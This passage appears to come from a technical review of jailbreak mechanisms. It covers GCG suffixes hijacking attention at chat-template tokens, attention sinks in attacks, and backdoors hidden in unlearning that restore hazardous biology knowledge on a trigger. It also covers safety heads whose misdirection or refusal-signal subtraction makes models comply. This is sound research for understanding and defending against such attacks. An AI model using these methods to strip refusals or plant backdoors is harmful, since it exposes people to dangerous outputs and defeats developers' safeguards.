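The score also accounts for cancellation between heads. If one head adds a vector from the suffix and another adds its exact opposite, the contributions cancel and the suffix's dominance in that layer is zero, even though an average of attention weights would make the suffix look influential.

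Perpendicular contributions count by the square of their length, so in the example the suffix's contribution is three times as long as the instruction's but has nine times the dominance. A contribution with a dominance of 2% can therefore be one seventh as long as the rest of the output combined, which is small but not negligible.

The formula also contains no refusal direction, so a dominant suffix may weaken refusal, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on what it writes. If refusal is the vertical axis in the example, the suffix has 90% of the dominance but writes nothing for or against refusal. It weakens refusal only by taking attention from the instruction, whose contribution falls from 1.25 units to 1.

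### What successful suffixes do to the template tokens

Successful GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the template tokens as other suffixes did, while the instruction's share fell almost to zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking and describe it as aggressive and irregular. These suffixes influenced the template tokens far more than text just before them usually does.

Since the shares sum to 1, a larger share for the suffix has to reduce another share, but not necessarily the instruction's. The suffix could have gained at the expense of the first token or the template tokens, which also attend to one another. The instruction's near-disappearance is therefore a finding about these attacks rather than a by-product of the arithmetic. It fits what Arditi and colleagues saw in their eight heads, and extends it from attention weights to the content the heads deliver.

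In a successful jailbreak, the model still uses the request, since it answers the particular harmful question that the attacker asked. The answer's tokens can attend to the instruction directly. The suffix tokens can too, since they come after it, and by the middle layers their vectors probably contain a good deal of information about the request. When a head reads this information from the suffix, the dominance score counts it as the suffix's contribution, because the score records the position the head reads from, not where the information first entered the text.

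This leaves two possible explanations for the measurement. Information about harm may never reach the template tokens, so nothing there triggers a refusal. Or it may reach them through the suffix tokens, but in a form that no longer triggers refusal. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by testing whether the template tokens still represent the request as harmful during a successful suffix attack.

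### Why some suffixes work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues next asked whether suffixes that hijack more strongly are more universal. In Gemma2-2B, a suffix's dominance at layer 20 correlated with its universality at 0.55. The corresponding correlation in Qwen2.5 was 0.62.

The correlation is unlikely to be a fluke. Even if only the 300 search runs count as independent observations, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.62. Its cause is less certain. A suffix from an early step of the search is likely to have low dominance and low universality because it is unfinished. Including such suffixes may raise the correlation, even if dominance barely predicts which finished suffixes are most universal. Computing the correlation for finished suffixes alone would settle this.

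Interventions give better evidence of a causal link. Strengthening the hijacking made suffixes more universal, and weakening it with a defence called Hijacking Suppression at least halved the attack's success.

Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which is 30% for 0.55 and 38% for 0.62. Most of the difference between suffixes that work on a few requests and those that work on hundreds must therefore come from something other than their dominance in that layer.

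In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) identify several likely sources of the remainder. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B), then looked for properties that predict whether a suffix made for one question will work on another.

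One useful predictor was how strongly the model represents the bare question along the refusal direction $v$. Another was the suffix push, the amount by which a suffix reduces that component. For question $i$ and suffix $j$,

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

where $a_i$ is the residual stream vector for the question alone and $a_{ij}$ the vector for the question with the suffix. Suffixes with a larger push transferred to more questions, and questions with a weaker refusal component gave way more easily.

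Suppose that a model complies whenever the refusal component falls below 4, and that five questions start at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A suffix that lowers the component by 3.5 works on the two questions that start lowest, while one that lowers it by 5.5 works on four of the five. Real models have no sharp threshold, and a suffix's effect varies from question to question, but the example shows why universality depends on the questions as well as the suffix. The same suffix would look much more universal when tested on borderline questions than on questions the model firmly refuses.

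Dominance measures how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, while push measures how far the refusal component falls as a result of everything the model computes, including its MLPs. Two suffixes could be equally dominant even if one's contribution strongly opposes refusal and the other's is irrelevant to it. The second suffix would probably be much less universal. If an attack needs both control over the template tokens and suitable content, we would expect a correlation well below 1.

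A dominant suffix may weaken refusal even if its content is irrelevant to refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how far a suffix moves the residual stream perpendicular to the refusal direction. Larger shifts correlated with transfer, though less strongly than the push against refusal did, and the strength of the correlation varied by model. One possible reason is that models rescale the residual stream vector before each layer processes it. If a suffix adds a long perpendicular component, rescaling shrinks the refusal component, even if the suffix itself left that component unchanged.

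The subject of a request, by contrast, is a poor predictor of whether a suffix will transfer to it. Ball and colleagues tested every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. The semantic similarity between the original question and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. When their statistical model also allowed for differences between individual questions and individual suffixes, the figure rose to 61–79%. Some suffixes even failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. Universality therefore seems to depend largely on how potent the suffix is and how firmly the model refuses, rather than on how well the suffix matches the topic.

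Dominance also leaves transfer between models unexplained. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than the reverse. A suffix's keys depend on the weight matrices of the model processing it, which differ between these two models, so there is no obvious reason why tokens that capture attention in one should also do so in the other. Measuring the dominance of transferred suffixes in the receiving model would show whether they hijack attention there too or succeed in some other way.

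### Small models and a single attack method

These results on attention come from small open models, and success rates do not reliably carry over to larger ones. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG succeeded less often as model size increased. The three models they tested had 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters and came from different developers, so differences in safety training could explain some of the decline.

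Comparing models within one family avoids part of this problem. Arditi and colleagues list GCG's success rates on the three sizes of Llama-2 with the default system prompt. They give separate rates for the version of GCG that makes a suffix for each request and for two versions that produce general suffixes, one of them designed to transfer between models.

| Model | Suffix made for each request | General suffix | General suffix designed to transfer |
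|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 28.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |

Suffixes made for each request worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest. Only the ordinary general suffixes became clearly weaker with size. In the Qwen models from the same comparison, those general suffixes did not weaken between 7 and 14 billion parameters, with success rates of 73.3% and 75.5%. Evidently, size alone does not reliably protect against GCG. We can't tell from success rates whether suffixes also dominate the template tokens in the larger models.

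The other limit is the choice of attack. A GCG suffix sits directly before the template tokens and has no persuasive meaning. A role-play jailbreak often puts most of its text before the request and may work by changing how the model interprets the request. Such a prompt could succeed with ordinary dominance scores, in which case a defence that looks for unusual dominance would miss it.

In reasoning models, the template tokens come before the chain of thought, and the answer may start thousands of tokens later. A suffix that dominates the template region therefore directly controls only how the reasoning begins. That may be enough, because Ri and colleagues could often predict eventual refusal from the first reasoning token. But a long chain of thought gives the model many more chances to attend to the request, and the forced-agreement experiment on Gemma2-2B suggests that a model can still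 refuse after a compliant start if the suffix no longer affects its template tokens.

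## Attention sinks and how attacks use them

Language models direct much of their attention to tokens that carry almost no information, even in ordinary text. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in a 15-billion-parameter model with standard attention. Averaged over the model's layers, 46.7% of attention went to the first token of the text, and in one layer the figure was 83%. Such a token is called an attention sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a token is a sink only if its attention weight is both large and out of proportion to what the token contributes.

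### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Suppose an attention head finds the opening bracket that matches a closing one. In a text without brackets there is nothing to match, but softmax still makes the head's attention weights sum to 1. If the head spread its attention evenly, it would add an average of irrelevant content to the residual stream. Putting nearly all its attention on one token with a very small value vector interferes less, because the head then adds almost nothing.

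For the first token to receive 90% of a head's attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, its raw score has to be about 9.1 higher than their average. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is then about a tenth of what it would be without the sink. When a relevant token appears, its score can exceed the sink's, and the head then attends to that token.

Experiments that relax the sum-to-1 rule support this explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with a sigmoid function that scores each token independently. Su and colleagues describe a smaller change, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1. This change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

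A sink's key has to match almost any query. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give it a high score. GPT-2 gets this match partly from a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries. This vector shifts a given token's score by the same amount for every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that deleting the vector drastically weakened the sink.

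Sinks may also be useful in themselves. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after dozens of layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink limits this blending because it leaves the current token's vector almost unchanged.

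### Where sinks appear

The first token is the usual sink because it is the only one that every position can attend to. Full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning can become sinks too. According to Su and colleagues, sinks are weak in the earliest layers and grow much stronger in the middle and later ones.

Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge during pretraining, so safety training starts with a model whose heads already use them. The researchers could also move the sink away from the first token by changing the training data or objective. This suggests that any token with a suitable key can serve as a sink, including one that an attacker has added.

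### How value vectors determine a sink's effect

An attention head's contribution to refusal depends on its attention weights and the values it reads. A new sink can therefore reduce that contribution by drawing weight away from the request, by supplying a value that opposes refusal, or both.

For example, a head might split its attention equally between the first token, which adds nothing to the head's output, and a harmful request, which would push towards refusal by 4 units if it received all of the attention. An attacker could then add a suffix token that takes half of the head's attention.

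| Case | Weight on first token | Weight on request | Weight on suffix token | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 2 |
| Suffix token writes nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suffix token would write −2 at full attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows have identical attention weights, so only a measure that includes the values, such as the dominance score, could distinguish them.

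A suffix can also stop a head from attending to the request without creating a new sink. If the suffix changes the query at a template token so that the query no longer matches the request, the head's attention falls back on the first token. The head would then look inactive rather than manipulated.

### Suffix tokens as sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested how much the sinks in adversarial suffixes affect attack success. Amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%.

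Both figures are maxima, so the typical effect could be much smaller. The 276% must be a relative increase, since a success rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. An increase of that size makes the success rate 3.76 times as high, so the largest gain came from a fairly weak attack that originally succeeded less than 27% of the time. A cut of 84% would lower a success rate of 50%, for example, to 8%.

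The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens change the residual stream along this direction, and the changes add up across layers and suppress refusal. This resembles the last row of the table. Such tokens are hardly sinks by Su and colleagues' definition, because they contribute something important. The result fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that successful suffixes supply much of what the template tokens receive, since a suffix with near-zero values could not do this.

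The interventions suggest that sinks play a causal role, but strengthening anything that opposes refusal should help a jailbreak, whether or not it comes from a sink. To show that sinks have a larger effect than other suffix tokens, an experimenter would have to amplify those other tokens by the same amount and compare the results.

Adversarial tokens do not have to come just before the template. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) used GCG to produce adversarial prefixes as well as suffixes, and found that trying both positions substantially increased attack success. A prefix can influence every token of the request, and a defence that looked for new sinks only at the end of the prompt could miss it. The paper also calls it short-sighted to judge a token's importance in an attack by attention alone.

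### Triggers near the start of the text

Sinks may also help an attacker who tampers with a model's training. In unlearning, developers train a finished model to forget something, such as copyrighted text or hazardous biology. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that whoever carries out the unlearning can hide a backdoor in the model. The model passes the usual tests of forgetting, but the knowledge returns when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

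They worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Harry Potter books and placed the trigger at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for reproducing the books word for word.

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Backdoor, trigger at the start | 0.0 | 90.7 |
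| Backdoor, trigger in the middle | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Backdoor, trigger at the end | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Two other triggers, a string of symbols and a phrase that encourages careful reasoning, showed the same pattern. They restored scores of 57 and 80 when placed at the start of the prompt, and almost nothing when placed elsewhere. The trigger's wording mattered much less than its position, and small changes to the wording left recovery at about 89.

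Shang and colleagues attribute the importance of position to attention sinks, which they locate in the first eight tokens. Later positions attend heavily to these tokens, so a trigger there can influence the whole computation. To test this, they zeroed all attention to the first eight tokens. Word-for-word recovery fell from 90.7 to 0.14, while the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell only from 60.5 to 58.0.

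A weakness of this test is that the trigger is in those eight positions. Blocking them stops the model from reading the trigger, which would disable a backdoor whether or not it depended on sinks. The block also made the model worse at forgetting. On questions about the books, its score without the trigger rose from 24.4 to 32.9, while its score with the trigger fell from 55.5 to 40.8. Blocking only the first token, which is the usual sink but not part of the trigger, would be a more precise test.

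In another experiment, the researchers put three irrelevant tokens in front of the trigger, and word-for-word recovery dropped to 1.4, even though the trigger still began inside the eight-token region. The model may have learned to respond to a phrase in one exact position, which need not have much to do with sinks. But that would not explain why training with a trigger in the middle or at the end failed, so early positions seem to have an advantage in unlearning.

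The advantage doesn't extend to ordinary backdoors. When the same team planted these in Llama-2-7B-Chat, without any unlearning, triggers worked about equally well in all three positions. Two backdoors that changed the model's judgement of sentiment succeeded every time. A third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, was weak in all three positions, with success rates of 31% to 36%, compared with 24% to 26% without the trigger. Shang and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses the path from most trigger positions to the forgotten knowledge, leaving only the path through the sinks.

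### What the value norms add

The length, or norm, of a token's value vector limits how much a head can write from it. Sinks normally have small value norms. Shang and colleagues found unusually large value norms at the first eight positions in the backdoored model, even when the trigger was absent. They interpret this as the sinks changing from absorbing spare attention to carrying the backdoor's signal.

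The backdoor did not get weaker when they kept the value norms close to those of normal models, which complicates this interpretation. Word-for-word recovery rose from 70.6 to 90.7 with the main trigger and stayed the same with the other two. The enlarged norms therefore can't be essential to the backdoor. Part of the signal may lie in the direction of the value vectors, which their norms don't capture.

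Concealment was the more consistent benefit to the attacker. With all three triggers, the version with normal value norms appeared more convincingly to have forgotten the books. An auditor who looked only for unusually large value vectors near the start of the text might therefore miss a carefully made backdoor.

The attack also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, when the team made it unlearn hazardous biology. The model's accuracy on a test of this knowledge was 80.5% before unlearning. After backdoored unlearning, it was 34.6% without the trigger and 69.8% with it. The threat is narrower than a jailbreak because the attacker must control the unlearning process, but it matters to anyone who downloads a model that someone else has supposedly made safe.

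### Models with learned sinks or gates

Developers might consider removing sinks to prevent attackers from exploiting them, but this is risky in a finished model. Su and colleagues describe an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its 6,144 small expert networks. Deleting three experts made the sinks collapse, and the model began to produce repetitive, uninformative text. The deletion may have damaged more than the sinks, but the result shows that sinks can be closely tied to a model's normal operation.

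A safer option is to train a model that doesn't need a token as a sink. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such design. Each head learns a number $b$, which enters the softmax denominator alongside the scores $z$ of the actual tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{t \le i} e^{z_{it}}}$$

The term $e^b$ works like an attention sink with no value vector. When no token matches the query well, $e^b$ makes up most of the softmax denominator, so the head can attend to almost nothing.

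*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that these models still use the first token as a sink in their middle layers. The paper suggests that they do this because a learned sink without a value vector can't add anything to the residual stream. If so, first-token sinks provide a constant contribution to the residual stream as well as absorbing spare attention.

Qiu and colleagues removed sinks more completely by adding a gate to each head. The gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the vector $x_i$ at the current position, that multiplies the head's output:

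$$h'_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\, h_i$$

Here $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A head can now close its gate when no token is relevant to it. The gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 7.3%, and a version with a separate gate for each output dimension reduced it to 4.8%.

The less successful variants help explain why gates work. The first token still received 30.1% of attention when all heads shared the same gates, 36.4% when the gates could not depend on the input, and 45.1% when they could not close below one half. Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head could switch itself off for a particular query, as the nothing-to-read explanation predicts.

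Gates also let smaller models train successfully at a learning rate that made the ungated version fail. After the researchers extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ungated one 31.7. So although removing sinks from a finished model can dangerously destabilise it, that is not a reason to keep them in a new one. Developers still generally have to train gated models from scratch, and Su and colleagues report that ways to convert existing models with less compute remain largely unexplored.

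### Would sink-free models resist jailbreaks?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of jailbreaks on models with and without attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues evaluated language, knowledge, mathematics, coding and long contexts. The safety work in Su and colleagues' survey covers backdoors, adversarial images and a fine-tuning defence that monitors attention to sinks, but includes no such comparison.

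The formulas give little reason to expect that removing sinks would be enough to stop these attacks. A learned sink does not change the ratio between the attention weights on any two tokens, so a suffix token whose score is 3 higher than a request token's still receives about 20 times as much attention. A gate that multiplies a head's output also preserves the balance between suffix and request. The gate might even give attackers a new target, because a suffix that closed the gates of the heads that support refusal would suppress their output without redirecting any attention.

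The best argument in favour is that heads that never learned to rely on sinks might be harder for an attacker to capture. In a standard model, many queries match the key of a sink, so an attacker's token may be able to draw attention by imitating that key. Qiu and colleagues released gated models that would allow a direct test. Researchers could give a gated model and its ungated counterpart the same safety training, run a new suffix search against each, and compare the success rates and the suffixes' dominance at the template tokens.

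## Which attention heads carry refusal, and what happens when they are removed or misdirected

An attack that redirects attention can weaken refusal only if it affects heads that matter to refusal, which researchers call safety heads. Studies of these heads seem to conflict, mostly because each team used different criteria to choose heads, changed a different number of them and altered them in different ways. Srivastava and Panda zeroed the outputs of up to 20 safety heads in each of three models, and at most one refusal per model disappeared. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, masked a different set of heads and found that harmful answers rose substantially. Yin and colleagues altered only eight heads and made two Llama models comply with most harmful requests.

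### Flattening the attention of a single head

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first detailed search for safety heads. They disabled one head at a time and scored each head by how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful query. Since the intact model nearly always refuses, they took a large change as a sign that the head supports refusal.

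The researchers disabled attention heads in two ways. In the first, they multiplied the head's query matrix $W_Q$ by a tiny number. This pushes all its attention scores toward zero, so softmax gives each of the $i$ tokens that position $i$ can attend to nearly the same weight, about $1/i$. The head still produces output, but it is close to a plain average of the value vectors for those tokens. In the second, they multiplied the value matrix $W_V$ by a tiny number, which leaves the head's attention weights unchanged but shrinks its output to almost nothing.

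Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B both derive from Llama-2 and have 1,024 attention heads each. Flattening the attention of only the top-scoring head for each query raised compliance with harmful queries from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for heads that mattered across a whole set of queries. The table shows the average rise in compliance, in percentage points, after they disabled one to five of these heads.

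| Model and test set | Flattened attention | Shrunken output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, MaliciousInstruct | 68 | 2 |
| Llama-2, JailbreakBench | 63 | 0 |
| Vicuna, MaliciousInstruct | 11 | 13 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | 33 | 8 |

The Llama-2 rows suggest that misdirecting a head's attention does far more damage than removing its output. But the heads selected for the two edits were largely different in Llama-2, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of heads. The gap is smaller in Vicuna and disappears on one test set.

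These heads seem to depend little on safety training. When the team replaced all the attention parameters of the safety-trained model with those of its base model, the hybrid refused nearly as often as before. The base model's attention evidently already provides what refusal needs, and the parameters that turn this into a refusal are probably mostly outside attention.

### Three definitions of a safety head

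Srivastava and Panda define safety heads by where they read. Their Safety Attention Score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt while the model writes its answer:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the set of system-prompt positions and $O$ is the set of answer positions. The top head scores 0.74 in Mistral-7B, 0.59 in LLaMA-3-8B and 0.79 in Gemma-2-9B. The score doesn't measure what a head writes, so a head could score high and contribute nothing to refusal. The system prompt also contains the first token of the text, which is the usual attention sink, so some of the top heads may be idle.

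To identify safety heads, Huang and colleagues rank the heads for each harmful prompt by the size of their output along the refusal direction at the last token, regardless of sign, and mask the highest. A head that writes strongly against refusal therefore also ranks high, although masking it should make the model refuse more. The ranking is fairly stable across prompts. In Llama-2, four heads in layers 12 and 16 were among the top 50 for all 50 test prompts.

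Yin and colleagues selected the heads whose contribution to refusal fell under attack. To find them, they collected pairs of prompts in which the model refused a plain harmful request but complied with a jailbroken version, and compared each head's contribution on the two. *Depth Charge* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much disabling each one reduces a safety classifier's accuracy.

Different definitions of a safety head pick out heads in different layers. Huang and colleagues found theirs mainly in the middle and upper layers and noted that this disagrees with Zhou and colleagues, whose most important Llama-2 head is in layer 2. Most of the heads that Yin and colleagues found to lose their signal are in layers 0 to 3. The results probably differ because projecting onto the refusal direction captures only what a head writes there directly. The direction rarely appears in early layers, so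 a head that passes on information for later layers to turn into refusal would score low. Flattening such a head and measuring the change in the final output captures its indirect effect too. Yin and colleagues reach early heads by tracing the refusal direction backwards through the heads of each layer. They examined only the layers up to the one where they had measured the direction (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, layer 14 in Llama-2-7B), so they could not have found a safety head in the upper half of either model.

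### Why the results differ

Srivastava and Panda's null result is less surprising given which heads they zeroed. They chose heads that read the system prompt, but a safety-trained model can also refuse because of the request itself, which about a thousand other heads could still read. Huang and colleagues tested the same model, Llama-3-8B, without a system prompt, and it normally refused harmful requests. Disabling some of the heads that read the system prompt should therefore have little effect on refusal.

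Huang and colleagues, by contrast, masked the heads whose outputs contributed most to a direction already known to control refusal. Their result partly repeats Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing the direction suppresses refusal, but adds that a limited share of the heads produces much of the activation along it. In their published examples, Qwen gave a harmful answer with 20 heads masked, Llama-2 and Qwen-2 with 40, and Llama-3 with 50.

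They masked up to 200 heads, by which point the damage was general. The older Qwen model began to reply that it was not sure what the user meant. It gave no such replies with 50 heads masked, but they made up 4% of its answers at 100 heads, 36% at 150 and 46% at 200. The team did not compare its chosen heads with an equal number of random ones, so it is unclear how much of the rise in harmful answers is specific to these heads.

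The edit in the third study is stronger than removal. For each chosen head, Yin and colleagues took the direction $r_v$ in which the head's output supports refusal and subtracted a fixed multiple of it at the end of the instruction:

$$o \leftarrow o - \alpha\, r_v$$

They call this ablation, but it leaves the rest of the head's output intact and makes the head push against refusal. Zeroing a head removes only what it contributes, while subtraction can remove more. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component is above 5. The component is currently 10, and eight heads supply 0.5 each. Zeroing all eight leaves 6, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 2, so it complies.

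With eight heads edited, Llama-3-8B complied with 95.0% of harmful requests and Llama-2-7B with 81.6%. With every head in the group edited, the rates were 99.5% and 83.7%. The same edit on 20 or 21 random heads gave final rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%, so an arbitrary push against refusal is not enough. A stricter control would match the size of the push and draw the random heads from the same early layers, since a change in layer 1 can spread through many more layers than a change in layer 11.

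Larger models need more heads edited, but the share of examined heads is similar, at about 2% in both the smaller model (8 of 416) and Llama-3-70B (40 of 1,728). In Llama-3-70B, editing eight heads raised compliance only from about 6% to 7%, while editing 40 raised it to about 97%. The comparison is rough because the heads in the larger model were identified from only 40 successful attacks.

Simply removing parts of a model can also break refusal if those parts are chosen for that effect. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained on/off masks over the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find a small set whose removal makes the model comply. Before removal, 0.8% of harmful requests succeeded.

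| Parts removed | Attack success | General knowledge test (69.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |

The first row corresponds to about 91 heads, several times as many as Srivastava and Panda zeroed. Of the options, removing whole heads also harmed general knowledge the most and weakened refusal the least. Yu and colleagues define a neuron broadly, as one output of any weight matrix, so some of these neurons may lie inside attention layers. Even so, whole heads appear to be a coarse unit for locating refusal.

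The next table sets the experiments side by side.

| Study | Choice of heads | Edit | Heads edited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Largest effect on the model's output | Flatten attention | 1 | Compliance from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 |
| Srivastava and Panda | Most attention to the system prompt | Zero the output | Up to 20 | At most 1 refusal lost per model |
| Huang and colleagues | Largest output along the refusal direction | Mask the output | Up to 200 | Substantial rise in harmful answers |
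| Yin and colleagues | Loss of refusal signal under attack | Subtract refusal signal | 8 | 95.0% and 81.6% compliance |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained to break refusal when removed | Remove | About 91 | 60.2% attack success |

No two rows share both a selection method and an edit, so the table cannot say which of the two matters more.

### Does safety lie in the routing?

Srivastava and Panda go further, arguing from their experiments that safety lies in the routing these heads perform and that no head is a removable safety component. When a head is disabled, the rest of the network compensates, but when an attacker redirects it, the head keeps producing output that later layers treat as the usual safety signal.

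The evidence compares removing heads with misdirecting them. Zeroing up to 20 heads flipped one of 39 refusals in Mistral-7B, one of 49 in LLaMA-3-8B and none of 50 in Gemma-2-9B. The misdirection experiment left every head in place and added a few tokens before the user's request to draw attention away from the system prompt. On 200 harmful prompts, this flipped 72 refusals in Mistral (36%), 60 in LLaMA-3 (30%) and 2 in Gemma (1%). In one Mistral example, the top safety head gave about three quarters of its attention to the system prompt without the added tokens. With them, it gave 74% to the tokens and about 10% to the system prompt, and the model complied.

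Within LLaMA-3, attacks also succeeded more often when they misdirected more attention. All 60 flipped prompts had lost more than 55% of the targeted attention, and flips became much more common when the loss exceeded 70%.

However, the zeroing and misdirection experiments are not equivalent. Zeroing changed at most 20 heads, while misdirection targeted every head in three layers (96 heads each in Mistral and LLaMA-3), and the added tokens could also affect all the other heads. A small pilot made the comparison closer by aiming the tokens at the top 20 heads. This flipped 5 of 10 prompts in Mistral, 3 in LLaMA-3 and none in Gemma, about the same as targeting whole layers, but these tokens could also change anything else in the model.

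In the same pilot, tokens chosen only to make a compliant answer more likely, with no attention target, flipped 4 of 10 prompts in Mistral and none in LLaMA-3. This weakens the evidence from Mistral, which also refused only 78% of harmful prompts before any intervention. Its refusals may simply be easy to disrupt, and the study has no random-token control to show how easy.

The scoring method could inflate the success rates a little. Srivastava and Panda say their phrase matching cannot inflate them, but it would count a garbled answer with no refusal phrase as compliance. Zhou and colleagues also matched phrases but counted very short or repetitive answers as failures.

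Llama-3-8B normally refuses even without a system prompt, so reduced attention to safety instructions is unlikely to be the whole reason it complies. The added tokens probably also draw attention away from the harmful request or contribute something that opposes refusal. Misdirecting a head may also do more damage than removing it because the head is normally idle. If it attends mostly to the first token and outputs almost nothing, zeroing it has almost no effect, while redirecting it makes it produce output. That output could do damage even if the head had never carried a safety signal.

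A smaller problem is that the researchers ranked the heads on the same 200 prompts they later attacked. They call a test on separate prompts their most urgent follow-up. The ranking probably depends little on which requests they used, because it averages attention to a system prompt over all 200.

Three models are also too few to explain why Gemma resisted. Srivastava and Panda note that its top 20 heads are spread over 14 layers. If each layer carried an equal part of the safety signal, silencing three would leave 11/14 of it, or 79%. But spread alone doesn't explain the results, since Mistral was more vulnerable than LLaMA-3 despite having its top heads in 12 layers rather than 7. The researchers suggest that vulnerability depends on the share of safety attention in the few layers an attack can reach. Differences in safety training would explain the pattern equally well.

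To test the routing claim directly, a researcher could leave the added tokens in the prompt and restore the original attention weights only in the chosen heads. If refusal returned, misdirecting those heads would be necessary for the attack. For now, the flattening experiment on Llama-2 is probably better evidence that misdirecting a head can do more harm than removing it, since the experiment changes one head at a time and adds no text.

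### Suppressed and persistent heads

Yin and colleagues studied which safety signals survive a successful jailbreak. They used four kinds of attack: GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR (in which another language model rewrites the request). Of about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept those that succeeded where the plain request had failed. This left 176 pairs of plain requests and jailbreaks for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

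For every head, they recorded the contribution to refusal on harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts, and measured how far the distributions overlap:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

An overlap of 1 means two distributions are identical, and 0 means they share nothing. The researchers first kept the heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless prompts, since these heads respond to harm. They then compared plain harmful prompts with jailbroken ones.

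| Behaviour under attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | 80 heads | 43 heads |
| Weaker refusal signal (suppressed heads) | 21 heads | 20 heads |
| Stronger refusal signal (persistent heads) | 17 heads | 19 heads |

The last two groups are the paper's "adversarially compromised heads" and "safety-aligned heads". The suppressed heads are the ones in the subtraction experiment. Only about a fifth of the heads that respond to harm are suppressed, so most of the response survives the attack. The counts depend on the cut-off. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed and 8 persistent heads, and at 0.6 it has 45 and 51.

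The suffix experiments left open whether the model still represents a request as harmful while it complies. The persistent heads, which lie mostly in layers 5 to 12, are relevant to this question. The middle layers retain a weaker signal of harm during successful attacks. The average size of the heads' activations along their refusal directions was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Suppressing the persistent heads reduced the remaining signal by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so they contribute to it, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

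It is less certain what the persistent heads respond to. Their signal grows stronger under attack, mainly because of the text the attacker added, so they may be detecting that the prompt looks like a jailbreak rather than that the request is harmful. Wrapping harmless requests in the same attack text would test this. If the heads responded just as strongly, their signal would be a poor indicator of whether a request is harmful.

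### What the token attribution measures

To find out which tokens suppress a head, Yin and colleagues split its refusal signal into a contribution from each token $k$:

$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r_v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$A_k$ is the attention weight from the end of the instruction to token $k$, and $v_k$ is that token's value vector. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed from the head's signal on harmless prompts. Because the weights sum to 1, the contributions add up to the head's standardised signal, and the researchers could total them separately for the harmful request and the attack text.

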